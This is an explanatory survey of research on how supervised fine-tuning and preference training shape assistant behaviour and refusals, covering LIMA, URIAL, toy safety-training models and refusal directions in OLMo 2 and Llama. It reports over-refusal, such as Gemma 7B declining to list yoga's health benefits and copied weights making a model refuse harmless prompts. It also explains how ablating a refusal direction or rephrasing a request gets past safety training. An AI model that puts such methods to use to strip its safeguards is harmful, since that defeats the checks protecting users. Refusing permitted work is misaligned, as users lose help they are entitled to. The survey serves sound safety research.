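Zhou and colleagues proposed the original superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that assistant training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people. On this view, SFT adds very little knowledge and mostly teaches the model what an assistant's response looks like. Zhou and colleagues inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough for SFT.

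LIMA directly tested the claim about data, though only for chat. It supports the claims about knowledge and format less directly, because 1,000 examples seem too few to have taught the model everything it used in its answers.

### Format, and assistants made by prompting

If SFT teaches only format, a base model and its fine-tuned version should mostly agree on the words that carry content. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a chat model write a response and then checked how highly the base model ranked each token in it. They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version, which had both SFT and reinforcement learning, and with Vicuna 7B, which had only SFT. They also compared Mistral 7B with its SFT version. On average, the base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7 percent of the time and in its top three 92.2 percent of the time. In all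 three pairs, only 5 to 7 percent of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Many of these were words such as "However", "Here" and "cannot", and the differences were largest near the start of the response.

Counting the tokens where the base and chat models differ can understate a change in behaviour. At each position the base model is given everything the chat model has written so far, so after "I cannot" it will readily complete the refusal. A single different token can turn compliance into refusal, yet it counts the same as a change in greeting. Lin and colleagues class safety disclaimers as stylistic, but those tokens are the behaviour that matters for harmlessness.

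Lin and colleagues also tried to produce an assistant without changing any weights. Their prompt, URIAL, describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gives three example exchanges. It is about a seventh as long as Anthropic's 14 conversations. In one exchange, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the response offers sympathy, constructive suggestions and an explanation of the ethical problem. OpenAI models scored responses from 1 to 5. With URIAL, the Mistral 7B base model averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own SFT version. Llama 2 7B averaged 4.33 with URIAL, slightly below its chat version's 4.47. On hostile prompts, Llama 2 7B's safety score rose from 1.57 with a plain template to 4.29 with URIAL. A single example of a harmful request can't show everything that counts as harmful, so the base model must already have had some way of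 recognising similar requests.

Prompting did less well in a broader test. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more base models and scored them out of 10 on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations. Most of the official chat models outscored the prompted base models, and the gap was wider in the second turn. The base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 in the first turn and 5.04 in the second, while the finished GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03. Part of the gap came from the prompt, which contains only single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

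They also found that base models seem weaker than they are partly because of how people sample from them. When the researchers always took the most probable token and penalised repetition, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 in the first turn with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Its chat version scored about equally well under every sampling setting. SFT therefore seems to work partly by lowering the probability of the many poor continuations that random sampling would sometimes select, which makes good responses more reliable.

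Even the pairing of prompts with responses is largely dispensable. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA's responses and left the prompts blank. An automated judge preferred this model to one with ordinary SFT on the same data 43 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean equal quality. The base model won only 2.4 percent of the time against the same SFT model. Since training on responses alone never showed which response belonged to which prompt, the model must have learned the connection in pretraining. Consistent with this, the base model gave a prompt's own response a higher probability than a response to some other prompt 80 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the model with ordinary SFT. Base models fail as assistants because they give other kinds of text, such as more questions, a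 higher probability than either response.

Hewitt and colleagues then replaced training with three handwritten rules, which gradually raised the probability of ending the response, penalised repetition, and shifted the probabilities of 15 fixed tokens. Llama 2 7B with these rules won 24 percent of its comparisons with the SFT model. SFT on only poems did about as well, but SFT on chess games did no better than the base model. Llama 2's pretraining data may have included instructions and responses, but the blank-prompt result was almost the same for OLMo 7B, whose developers had not deliberately included any.

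The format claim therefore holds up well for ordinary chat, but fine-tuning also narrows the range of responses. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that base models respond to a question in a wide range of ways, while their chat versions respond much more uniformly. They could often prompt a base model to respond much as the chat model did. They argue that fine-tuning mostly makes certain existing responses more likely without changing their content. This is still a substantial change, because it determines which of several opinions or approaches a user sees.

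### Where a thousand examples are not enough

Mathematics is a harder case for the hypothesis, because a well-formatted answer can still be wrong. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, applied SFT to base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, using between 100 and 10,000 examples per task. They used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of error. On school mathematics and multi-step questions, formatting errors had largely levelled off after 100 examples, but reasoning errors continued to fall as the training set grew.

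Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $b$ depends on the model and task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by $10^{0.2}$, or about 1.6. This growth can't continue forever, since accuracy can't pass 100 percent, but over this range accuracy showed no sign of the early plateau expected under the data claim.

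Raghavendra and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, each fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. The version trained on LIMA's data solved 14.7 percent of the mathematics problems, and the version trained on mathematics solved 46.5 percent. But when GPT-4o compared their responses using the instructions from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA version 84 percent of the time and the mathematics version less than 1 percent of the time. This shows how easily a preference test can favor a well-formatted answer over a correct one. It doesn't overturn the original LIMA comparison, because that used human judges as well as GPT-4 and its prompts were mostly open-ended.

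Better scores don't prove that SFT taught the models to reason. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) separate training that makes reachable behaviour more likely from training that makes new behaviour reachable. They count behaviour as reachable if the model can produce it within a practical number of attempts. Without that limit, almost any output would count, because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts. In 50 independent attempts, it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If SFT raises its success rate to 50 percent per attempt, the benchmark score rises sharply, even though the solution was already reachable. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore refute the data claim for reasoning, but they don't establish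 whether SFT created the reasoning ability or made an existing one more likely to appear.

The evidence on how SFT affects factual knowledge is mixed. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events that took place after Llama 3 8B's training cutoff. A version that had already been through SFT on multi-step questions was better than the base model at learning these events and using them in its answers. So SFT can add facts, although this experiment was designed to add them and ordinary assistant training mostly is not. SFT may also make facts less accessible. When Lin and colleagues asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the Mistral 7B base model with URIAL correctly named Meta, while Mistral's SFT version answered that the name had not changed.

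### Changing only the output layer

The experiments so far compare what models write. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, went a step further by limiting where in the model a change could occur. A transformer's last layer produces an activation $h$, and an output matrix $W$ turns it into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues froze the whole base model and added a trainable correction to that matrix:

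$$\text{scores} = (W + \Delta W)\,h.$$

Chen and colleagues trained the correction $\Delta W$ to make the base model's next-token probabilities match the chat model's, minimising the KL divergence between them. The correction can change which word the model chooses given $h$, but it can't change how the earlier layers compute $h$ from the text. They call whatever the correction captures superficial knowledge.

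For Llama 2 7B, whose chat version had both SFT and reinforcement learning, they obtained these results:

| Version of Llama 2 7B | School mathematics solved | Most harmful rating on harmful requests | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 66% | 34% |
| Base model with URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 7% | 41% |
| SFT on LIMA's data | 5.8% | 84% | 42% |
| Base model with corrected output layer | 14.0% | 0% | 66% |
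| Chat model | 23.0% | 0% | 68% |

The corrected output layer reproduced all of the chat model's measured safety. On average across the 7B and 13B models, it reproduced only 58 percent of the gain in mathematics and 78 percent of the gain in truthfulness. The truthfulness gap was small at 7B but large at 13B, where the corrected model scored 55 percent and the chat model scored 71 percent.

One problem shows a limit of correcting the output layer. A customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the corrected output layer, it worked step by step and found the right subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. The correction made the base model set out its steps, which is a matter of format but also helps with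 the calculation. It did not make the model's addition reliable.

The row for LIMA's data gives reason to be cautious about the original safety test. SFT on those demonstrations made Llama 2 7B more likely to comply with harmful requests, which makes sense if nearly all of them show an assistant doing as the user asks. It made harmful responses less common in Mistral and Qwen models, but they were still far more common than in the chat models from those families. LIMA has 13 safety demonstrations, while Bianchi and colleagues needed a few hundred for a substantial improvement.

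The perfect safety score implies that the base model's last activation already contains enough information to tell harmful requests from the other prompts, which fits the idea that fine-tuning reuses existing features. But the training and test questions came from the same four datasets, and a request for help with a crime is easy to tell from a problem about donuts. The tests did not include harmless requests that sound dangerous. Also, a change to one layer is not necessarily small, since the output matrix of Llama 2 7B has about 131 million entries.

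### Measuring superficiality in bits

Much of this dispute turns on undefined words such as "capabilities" and "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

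the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model. $C(T_\delta)$ is the same quantity without the model. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that for many useful tasks $C(T_\delta)$ is large but $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is small.

A program to solve 90 percent of school mathematics problems, such as how many fruits three apples and two oranges make, would presumably be very long if written from scratch, because it would have to handle English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. With access to a pretrained model, the program might need only a few worked examples and an instruction to run the model.

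No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and recorded how long each was and how well it performed. Some contained a prompt, some a set of training examples with code to fine-tune the model on them, and some the weights of a LoRA adapter. They measured the length of text in bits after compressing it with the model. A token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is its SFT loss in different units. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 take about 3.3 bits.

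One program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the base model Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 percent on school mathematics. The Python script for the prompting methods took up 3,704 of those bits. A program of 3,992 bits raised the English-to-French translation score of Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4. Following precise formatting rules took more, with the best results needing slightly over 10 million bits, but that is still only about 1.25 megabytes, compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining.

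Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared checkpoints from before and after assistant training, which for Olmo 3 included SFT and reinforcement learning. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score in mathematics. After assistant training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score further. On this account, assistant training shortens the program needed to reach good performance that pretraining already made possible. The training data for both model families included material closely matched to the mathematics and formatting tests, which may explain part of the drop in program length.

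Raghavendra and colleagues object that performance continues to improve with more data, and Lambert repeats the objection in the Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. The definition is consistent with that improvement, because a task can need very little information to reach one score and much more to reach a higher one. For Olmo 3 32B, going from 72.2 to 78.4 percent took a program of about 151 kilobytes, and far longer programs barely improved on that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reject Chen and colleagues' use of the output layer to define what counts as superficial. Training only that layer for mathematics produced long, inaccurate programs, while a short prompt that left every layer unchanged did better.

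Vergara-Browne and colleagues' version of the hypothesis is clearer than the original, but it would be hard to refute. The measured lengths are only upper bounds, because a shorter program may exist, and nobody can measure how long a program would have to be without the model. They also decline to say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for adaptation to count as superficial.

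### What behaviour can show about internals

A small amount of information can change a model's internals a great deal. A program containing a few compressed examples may use them to update billions of weights, but its length includes only the examples, not the updates. A record of the weight changes can also be much larger than the data that produced them. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, a compressed record at one bit per parameter would take 3 billion bits, while the entire mathematics training set takes about 30 million. Neither figure describes how the model's computation changed.

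LIMA's behaviour makes some accounts of its internals less likely. Thirteen refusals can't teach a model from scratch what harm is, so when LIMA withheld a celebrity's address, it was almost certainly drawing on distinctions learned in pretraining. But SFT could have used those distinctions in at least two ways. It might have made careful, polite prose more likely in general, and such prose on the web tends to discourage wrongdoing. Or it might have connected an existing feature for harmful requests to the words of a refusal. In both cases a few examples would be enough, a prompt could replace training, and most tokens would stay the same, so only an intervention on the model's internals would distinguish them. Removing the harm feature should stop the refusals if SFT had connected them to it, but have much less effect if SFT had only changed the general tone.

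Vergara-Browne and colleagues first tried to study the hypothesis by tracking how SAE features change during adaptation. They gave up after some months because SAEs trained on the same checkpoint learned very different features, so they couldn't tell whether a change in features came from the model or from the SAE.

LIMA also provides little evidence about what larger training runs do. Olmo 3's assistant training used about 45 billion tokens, some 60,000 times as many as LIMA's. Even if 1,000 examples produce an assistant by reusing what the base model already had, Olmo 3's much larger training run gives the model far more opportunity to develop new features, particularly for mathematics and code, where more data continued to help.

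## A toy grammar model: how safety training separates harmful requests

Researchers don't know in advance which distinctions a full-size language model learned in pretraining, so they can't easily tell what SFT added. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training a small transformer on an artificial language in which they decided which requests were unsafe. The model has six layers and about three million parameters. It could follow instructions before safety training began, and each version then received only one kind of safety training. Differences between the versions therefore come from the training method, which is rarely true of chat models.

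### A task applied to a concept

Jain and colleagues treat a request as a task applied to a concept. "Design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are harmless but "design a bomb" is not, so whether a request is harmful depends on both the task and the concept.

In the artificial language, the concept is a string of 15 to 25 symbols generated by a grammar, a set of rules for expanding one symbol into others. The task is a pair of special tokens, each standing for a fixed substitution of symbols. Suppose one token turns a into b, b into c and c into a, and the other swaps a and b. The first substitution turns the string "a c" into "b a", and the second turns that into "a b", the correct answer.

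Jain and colleagues split the strings into two groups according to the branch of the grammar that produced them. Of the ten task tokens used in safety training, two are safe with both groups and two are unsafe with both. The other six are safe with one group and unsafe with the other, so for most tokens, safety depends on both the token and the group. When an input is unsafe, the model must replace every symbol of its answer with the same "null" token. The repeated token stands for a refusal and imitates how repetitive real refusals are.

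### SFT, DPO and unlearning

The three training methods differ in how they use unwanted responses. Let $\ell(y)$ be the SFT loss on a response $y$, $y^+$ the wanted response, and $y^-$ the unwanted one. For an unsafe input, $y^+$ is the null answer and $y^-$ is the result of following the instruction. For a safe input, the two are swapped.

SFT minimises $\ell(y^+)$ and never uses $y^-$. Unlearning minimises $\ell(y^+) - \gamma\,\ell(y^-)$, so it also pushes down the probability of the unwanted response. DPO maximises

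$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_0(y^+) - \ell(y^+)] - \gamma\,[\ell_0(y^-) - \ell(y^-)]\big),$$

where $\ell_0$ is the loss before safety training and $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This rewards the model for making the wanted response more likely than it was at the start, and the unwanted one less likely. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of each push.

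The table gives the percentage of output tokens that matched the stated answer at the larger of two learning rates. "Partly unsafe" inputs pair a safe task token with an unsafe one. "Unfamiliar" inputs use a task token that was not in the safety training but performs the same substitution as one that was.

| Method | Safe: instruction followed | Unsafe: null answer | Unsafe: instruction followed | Partly unsafe: instruction followed | Unfamiliar: instruction followed |
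|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99.9 | 99.8 | 51.6 | 88.1 | 100 |
| DPO | 98.6 | 99.6 | 11.8 | 31.5 | 96.1 |
| Unlearning | 99.8 | 99.9 | 5.0 | 27.1 | 98.5 |

On familiar inputs, all three methods look almost perfect on the first two measures. But SFT's two scores on unsafe inputs add up to more than 100 percent, so they can't describe the same output. The instruction-following test probably supplied the correct earlier symbols and had the model predict the next one. If so, the SFT model had learned to begin a refusal but would often continue an unsafe answer that had already been started.

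SFT also did worst on partly unsafe inputs, scoring 88.1 (lower is better). A lower learning rate doesn't explain this, because DPO still scored 56.1 at a tenth of the learning rate. None of the methods worked on unfamiliar tokens.

### Two clusters, and one dominant direction

To see what had changed inside the model, Jain and colleagues averaged the activations for safe inputs and for unsafe inputs at each layer. They then gave every input a score,

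$$\tau = \|a - \mu_U\| - \|a - \mu_S\|,$$

its distance from the unsafe average $\mu_U$ minus its distance from the safe average $\mu_S$. The score is positive for an activation closer to the safe average and negative for one closer to the unsafe average. After safety training the inputs formed two clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. A clustering algorithm that had no access to the labels also recovered the two groups in the later layers.

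SFT separated the clusters less than DPO and unlearning did. This fits the difference in their objectives, since SFT trains the model to give null answers but doesn't directly train it against the alternative. Among the safety-trained models, those with wider separation were less likely to follow unsafe instructions.

The unsafe cluster also changed shape. By the end of the DPO run, a single direction accounted for about 62 percent of the variance among unsafe activations, compared with 12 percent among safe activations, whose spread hardly changed during training. SFT changed the unsafe cluster in the same way. The dominant direction describes how unsafe inputs differ from one another, so it does not have to match a refusal direction, which separates unsafe inputs from safe ones.

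### Writing where the old weights could not

Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately by multiplying its activation by weight matrices. Jain and colleagues studied the change $\Delta W$ that safety training made to these matrices.

The null space of a matrix is the set of inputs that it turns into zero. The null space of its transpose, the matrix with rows and columns swapped, is the set of output directions that the original matrix can never write to. The main finding is that safety training wrote mostly into directions that the old weights could not reach.

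A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows why this would separate requests. Let the old weights and the change be

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The old weights keep the first number and set the second to zero. Their null space is every input of the form $(0, t)$, and because the matrix is symmetric, its output is also always zero along that axis. Suppose the second number is large when a request is unsafe, with $(1, 0)$ as a safe input and $(1, 1)$ as an unsafe one. The old layer maps both to $(1, 0)$, so later layers can't use this output to distinguish them. With the change added, the safe input still gives $(1, 0)$, but the unsafe one gives $(1, 0.9)$. If these outputs are the two cluster averages, the safe input has a $\tau$ of 0.9 and the unsafe input has a $\tau$ of −0.9.

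The same arithmetic explains the dominant direction. Unsafe inputs whose second number varies, say from 0.8 to 1.2, now spread out along an axis where the old layer gave them all zero.

The model in this example can also miss a harmful request if its unsafe component is weak. An input of $(1, 0.1)$ becomes $(1, 0.09)$. Its $\tau$ is 0.72, so the model treats it almost like a safe input, even if a person would consider it just as harmful as $(1, 1)$. An unfamiliar phrasing could weaken the unsafe component if the earlier layers represent it differently from the phrasings in the safety data. Likewise, Jain and colleagues found that inputs that got past the training had activations similar to those of safe inputs, and that $\Delta W$ barely affected them.

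On ordinary inputs, the strongest directions of the change responded much more to unsafe activations than to safe ones, for which the effect was close to zero. This selectivity developed gradually during training and was stronger under DPO than SFT.

The null-space result needs a baseline, because even a random direction would have about three quarters of its squared length outside the span of the first MLP matrix's outputs. That matrix maps 192 numbers to 768, so its outputs span at most 192 of the 768 dimensions. A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, which taught the model only to follow instructions, is more informative. Much less of the change from that fine-tuning fell outside the span of the old weights' outputs. The second MLP matrix showed the same pattern, even though it maps 768 numbers back to 192 and so has no automatic surplus of output dimensions. Its null space is approximate,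 because the analysis ignores directions that together make up less than 1 percent of the squared size of the old weights.

### Lower sensitivity to unsafe inputs

Jain and colleagues also measured how much the model's top output score changes when its input changes slightly. Safety training lowered this sensitivity for unsafe inputs and raised it for safe ones. The drop was larger under DPO and unlearning than under SFT.

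Some of this follows from the task, because all unsafe strings need the same null answer, while different safe strings usually need different answers. A model can therefore meet the objective by responding uniformly to unsafe strings. Low sensitivity makes it harder for a small change to an unsafe input to undo the refusal, but it gives little protection against a larger change that moves the input into the safe cluster, as the results for unfamiliar tokens show.

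### Scaling the change up

If $\Delta W$ causes the refusals, making it larger should strengthen them. Jain and colleagues tested this by setting the weights to

$$W_\alpha = W + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

for values of $\alpha$ from 0 (the model before safety training) to 1 (the model after it) and on to 1.5. The clusters moved steadily further apart as $\alpha$ grew. For the SFT model, going beyond 1 also made it less likely to follow unsafe instructions that had previously got past the training, with little loss on safe inputs. Scaling brought no comparable benefit to the DPO and unlearning models.

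In the two-number example, suppose a later layer refuses when the second output is above 0.45. An input of $(1, 0.4)$ produces 0.36 at $\alpha = 1$ and isn't refused, but it produces 0.54 at $\alpha = 1.5$ and triggers a refusal. The output for the safe input $(1, 0)$ doesn't change with $\alpha$. An input of $(1, 0.1)$ reaches only 0.135 at $\alpha = 1.5$, so the same scaling doesn't trigger a refusal for a request that the layer represents as only slightly unsafe.

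This suggests that SFT changes the weights in a useful way, but not strongly enough. In a related test, adding the weight change from unlearning to the SFT model also made it more resistant. These experiments are good evidence that the overall weight change controls refusal, but weaker evidence for the null-space account, because they scale everything that safety training altered. A direct test of that account would remove only the part of the change that lies outside the range of the old weights.

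### Checks on Llama 2 and Llama 3

For a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues wrote roughly 50 simple prompts and used GPT-4 to expand them to 500 safe and 500 unsafe ones. Llama 2 7B Chat and the chat version of Llama 3 8B separated the two kinds of prompt into clusters, while the Llama 2 base model did not. In Llama 2, the weight difference between the chat and base versions lay mostly in directions that the base weights cannot produce. Activations for unsafe prompts also moved further from their original space than those for safe prompts. Scaling up the weight difference widened the gap between clusters, as it had in the small model.

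These checks can't isolate the effect of SFT, because both chat models also had preference training or reinforcement learning, and Meta never released a version of Llama 2 with instruction training but no safety training. The prompts were also easier than those in the artificial language. Published examples of unsafe prompts include "hijack airplanes", "steal money" and "poison environment", in which the verb already shows the intent. A model could separate many of these from safe ones by vocabulary, without combining a task with a concept.

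The small model refuses by producing a null token, which is much simpler than a real refusal that may explain the problem or offer an alternative. A model that needs only one answer may need only one direction to produce it. The label "unsafe" was also arbitrary, so pretraining gave the small model no reason to group those combinations together. Ordinary text contains many clues about what people consider harmful, so the experiment may overstate how much of the distinction a real model has to learn during safety training. In slides about the work, Jain and colleagues presented the controlled setting as a way to "generate plausible hypotheses" and noted that they had checked only some of their claims on Llama.

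### Later tests of the picture

Later tests largely support the idea that refusals depend mainly on MLP weights. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from two safety-tuned models into the models they were tuned from, which had already had some assistant training. They used harmful prompts that the safety-tuned model refused and the original answered. In a Qwen-based pair, copying the MLP weights produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals out of 30 on three test sets, while copying the attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10. In a Llama 3.1 pair, the MLP weights produced 21, 4 and 17 refusals, and the attention weights produced 5, 0 and 0. MLPs in these models have roughly four to seven times as many weights as the attention parts, so the number of weights copied may explain some of the gap.

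Zong and colleagues found the most effective MLP weights in layers 8 to 11, well before the end of these networks, which have 28 and 32 layers. Jain and colleagues had focused on the last two layers of their small model, where the clusters were clearest. The two results are compatible, since a change in the middle of a network can have its most visible effect in later layers. But in the Qwen-based pair, the copied weights also made the model refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts.

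In larger models, safety training seems to change more than a single dominant direction. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, already a chat model, to refuse difficult harmful requests, using SFT in one run and DPO in another. In both runs, the largest direction of change predicted refusals well in the later layers. Smaller directions responded to features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories, and some of them strengthened or weakened the main one. In the SFT run, one direction was enough to describe the change in the first ten layers, but the number needed peaked around layer 20, then fell back to one at the end. In the DPO run, the number was still rising at the final layer.

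Researchers disagree most sharply about whether safety has its own subspace. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, studied five Llama and Qwen models. They took the main directions of the weight change from a base model to its aligned or safety-tuned version, then fine-tuned that version further on mathematics or on harmful responses. Keeping only the part of the new weight change along those directions preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large random part, both for better mathematics and for more harmful answers. When the new training data mixed mathematics with harmful examples, removing the part along those directions reduced both effects together.

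This is evidence against defences that try to preserve safety by protecting a few directions. It is weaker evidence against the null-space account, because Jain and colleagues started from a model that already followed instructions, while Ponkshe and colleagues started from a base model, so the change they measured also included learning to answer questions.

Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce activations in overlapping subspaces, but two groups can share a subspace and still be far apart. For example, the activations (1, 2) and (2, 1) are far from (11, 12) and (12, 11), but both pairs span the same plane. So the overlap doesn't rule out the clusters that Jain and colleagues found.

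It is less certain that SFT always separates harmful requests the least. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that a model needs for harmful responses but not for harmless tasks. In successive versions of OLMo 3 7B, these weights became easier to isolate as assistant training progressed, especially after preference training. After SFT alone, the separation depended largely on refusals and collapsed once the researchers disabled them. This agrees with the ranking in the small model, but preference training came after SFT here, so the result after preference training also includes SFT's effect.

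*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) measured the distance between clusters of safe and harmful prompts in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. All three training methods it tested widened the gap relative to the base model. Reinforcement learning on the model's own responses widened it least, less even than a supervised objective on existing data. None of the three was plain SFT, but the result suggests that a more elaborate method doesn't necessarily separate the clusters more.

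A second toy experiment suggests that pretraining matters. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string. The models had to infer which one to copy from examples in the prompt. Some models saw both tasks equally often throughout pretraining, while others started with mostly one task and gradually moved to an even mix. Bruijns and colleagues then used SFT to make each model refuse one task with a special token while still performing the other.

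The models with the even mix often refused the wrong task early in this training, while those that had learned one task first rarely did. Disabling a single attention block helps explain the difference. In the models that had learned one task first, this reduced accuracy at copying the first symbol to about 2 percent but left accuracy at copying the last at 99 percent. In the models with the even mix, it reduced both, to 52 and 43 percent, so the two tasks shared a pathway. Only 22 of the 100 models with the even mix had learned both tasks well enough to be included.

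After SFT, the model produced refusals using the same components that had performed the tasks before SFT. How selectively a model refuses may therefore depend on how pretraining arranged its abilities, as well as on the safety demonstrations.

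## OLMo 2: where the refusal direction comes from

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that in each of 13 full-size open chat models, one direction largely determined whether the model declined a request. A toy model that refuses by repeating one token may also need only one direction.

The Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint, or saved copy, of OLMo 2 after each stage of training. Researchers can compare these checkpoints to find which stage produced the refusal direction, which they can't do with only a finished chat model.

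### One direction in 13 chat models

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues classify the six Qwen and Yi models as aligned by fine-tuning and the other seven as aligned by preference training. If this classification is right, a refusal direction doesn't require preference training.

For each model, they took the difference between the average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each template token between the user's message and the response. They kept the candidate direction that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while changing other behaviour least.

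In the chat version of Llama 3 8B, removing this direction lowered the share of responses containing a stock refusal phrase from 95 to 1 percent. A safety classifier still rated 15 percent of the responses as safe, so a response without such a phrase wasn't always harmful. Adding the direction caused refusals. With it added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

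Removing the direction barely changed most scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so it has little to do with general ability. But all 13 models did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which suggests that the direction affects more than outright refusals. The direction also isn't the only thing that keeps a model safe. With its default system prompt, which asks for safe answers, Llama 2 7B still avoided giving a harmful answer to 77 percent of requests after the removal.

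Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. They named the "refusal direction" for what it does, and say it might represent harm or danger rather than refusal.

### The direction at each stage of OLMo 2

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tracked the refusal direction through the training of OLMo 2 1B, which has 16 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers. The five checkpoints were the base model, the model after SFT, the model after DPO, and two from reinforcement learning. At each checkpoint, Labunets re-estimated the direction from 60 harmful requests and measured how much removing it lowered the refusal rate.

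The base model rarely refused, and removing the refusal direction made almost no difference. All the later checkpoints refused nearly every request. In the SFT model, removing the direction lowered the refusal rate, but by much less than in the DPO and reinforcement learning models. Yet the SFT model's direction already pointed almost the same way as the final model's at every layer.

So SFT was enough to produce the direction, but the model came to depend on it more later. Perhaps the SFT model had other ways of declining that preference training made less important, or perhaps preference training strengthened the connection between the direction and the words of a refusal. Comparing the checkpoints doesn't show which explanation is right. The checkpoints differ in data and number of updates as well as training objective, so Labunets doesn't attribute the change to DPO itself.

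### Why refusals with the same opening push the same way

Labunets proposes that the direction is so dominant because refusals tend to begin with the same word. The SFT loss on the first token of a response pushes the last layer's activation $h$ in the direction

$$-\nabla_h L = w_r - \sum_k p_k w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the output matrix's vector for token $k$, $p_k$ is the probability the model gives that token, and $r$ is the token that opens the demonstrated refusal. The first term is identical for every refusal that opens with "I". Unless the model's predictions vary a lot between prompts, a request about poison and a request about fraud will then push the activation in nearly the same direction.

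Stable rank measures how concentrated such a set of pushes is. If each row of a matrix $M$ is one push, then

$$\operatorname{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared lengths of all the rows. The denominator is the largest part of that sum that lies along any single direction. Four pushes of (1, 0) have a total of 4, all along one direction, so their stable rank is 1. Two pushes of (1, 0) and two of (0, 1) also have a total of 4, but no direction accounts for more than 2, so their stable rank is 2.

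Labunets applies this to the opening tokens themselves. Each refusal becomes a row with a 1 in the column for its opening token and zeros elsewhere. With $N$ refusals, the total is $N$, and the most that one direction can account for is the number of refusals with the commonest opening. The stable rank is therefore

$$\operatorname{sr}(E) = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k},$$

where $c_k$ is the number of refusals that open with token $k$ and $f_k$ is their share of the total. For 100 refusals, this gives:

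| Openings | Share of the commonest | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 the same | 1 | 1 |
| 50 the same, the rest less common | 0.5 | 2 |
| Ten openings, 10 refusals each | 0.1 | 10 |

In the middle row, the stable rank is 2 even if the other 50 refusals all begin differently. Adding a few unusual refusals to a dataset therefore does little to raise the stable rank if half of the refusals still begin with "I'm sorry".

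This result is exact for the opening tokens, but the model's predictions and its many layers can distort the pattern before it reaches the activations. Labunets still found the activations to be highly concentrated. The activations for 60 harmful prompts, measured from the average harmless activation, had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3.

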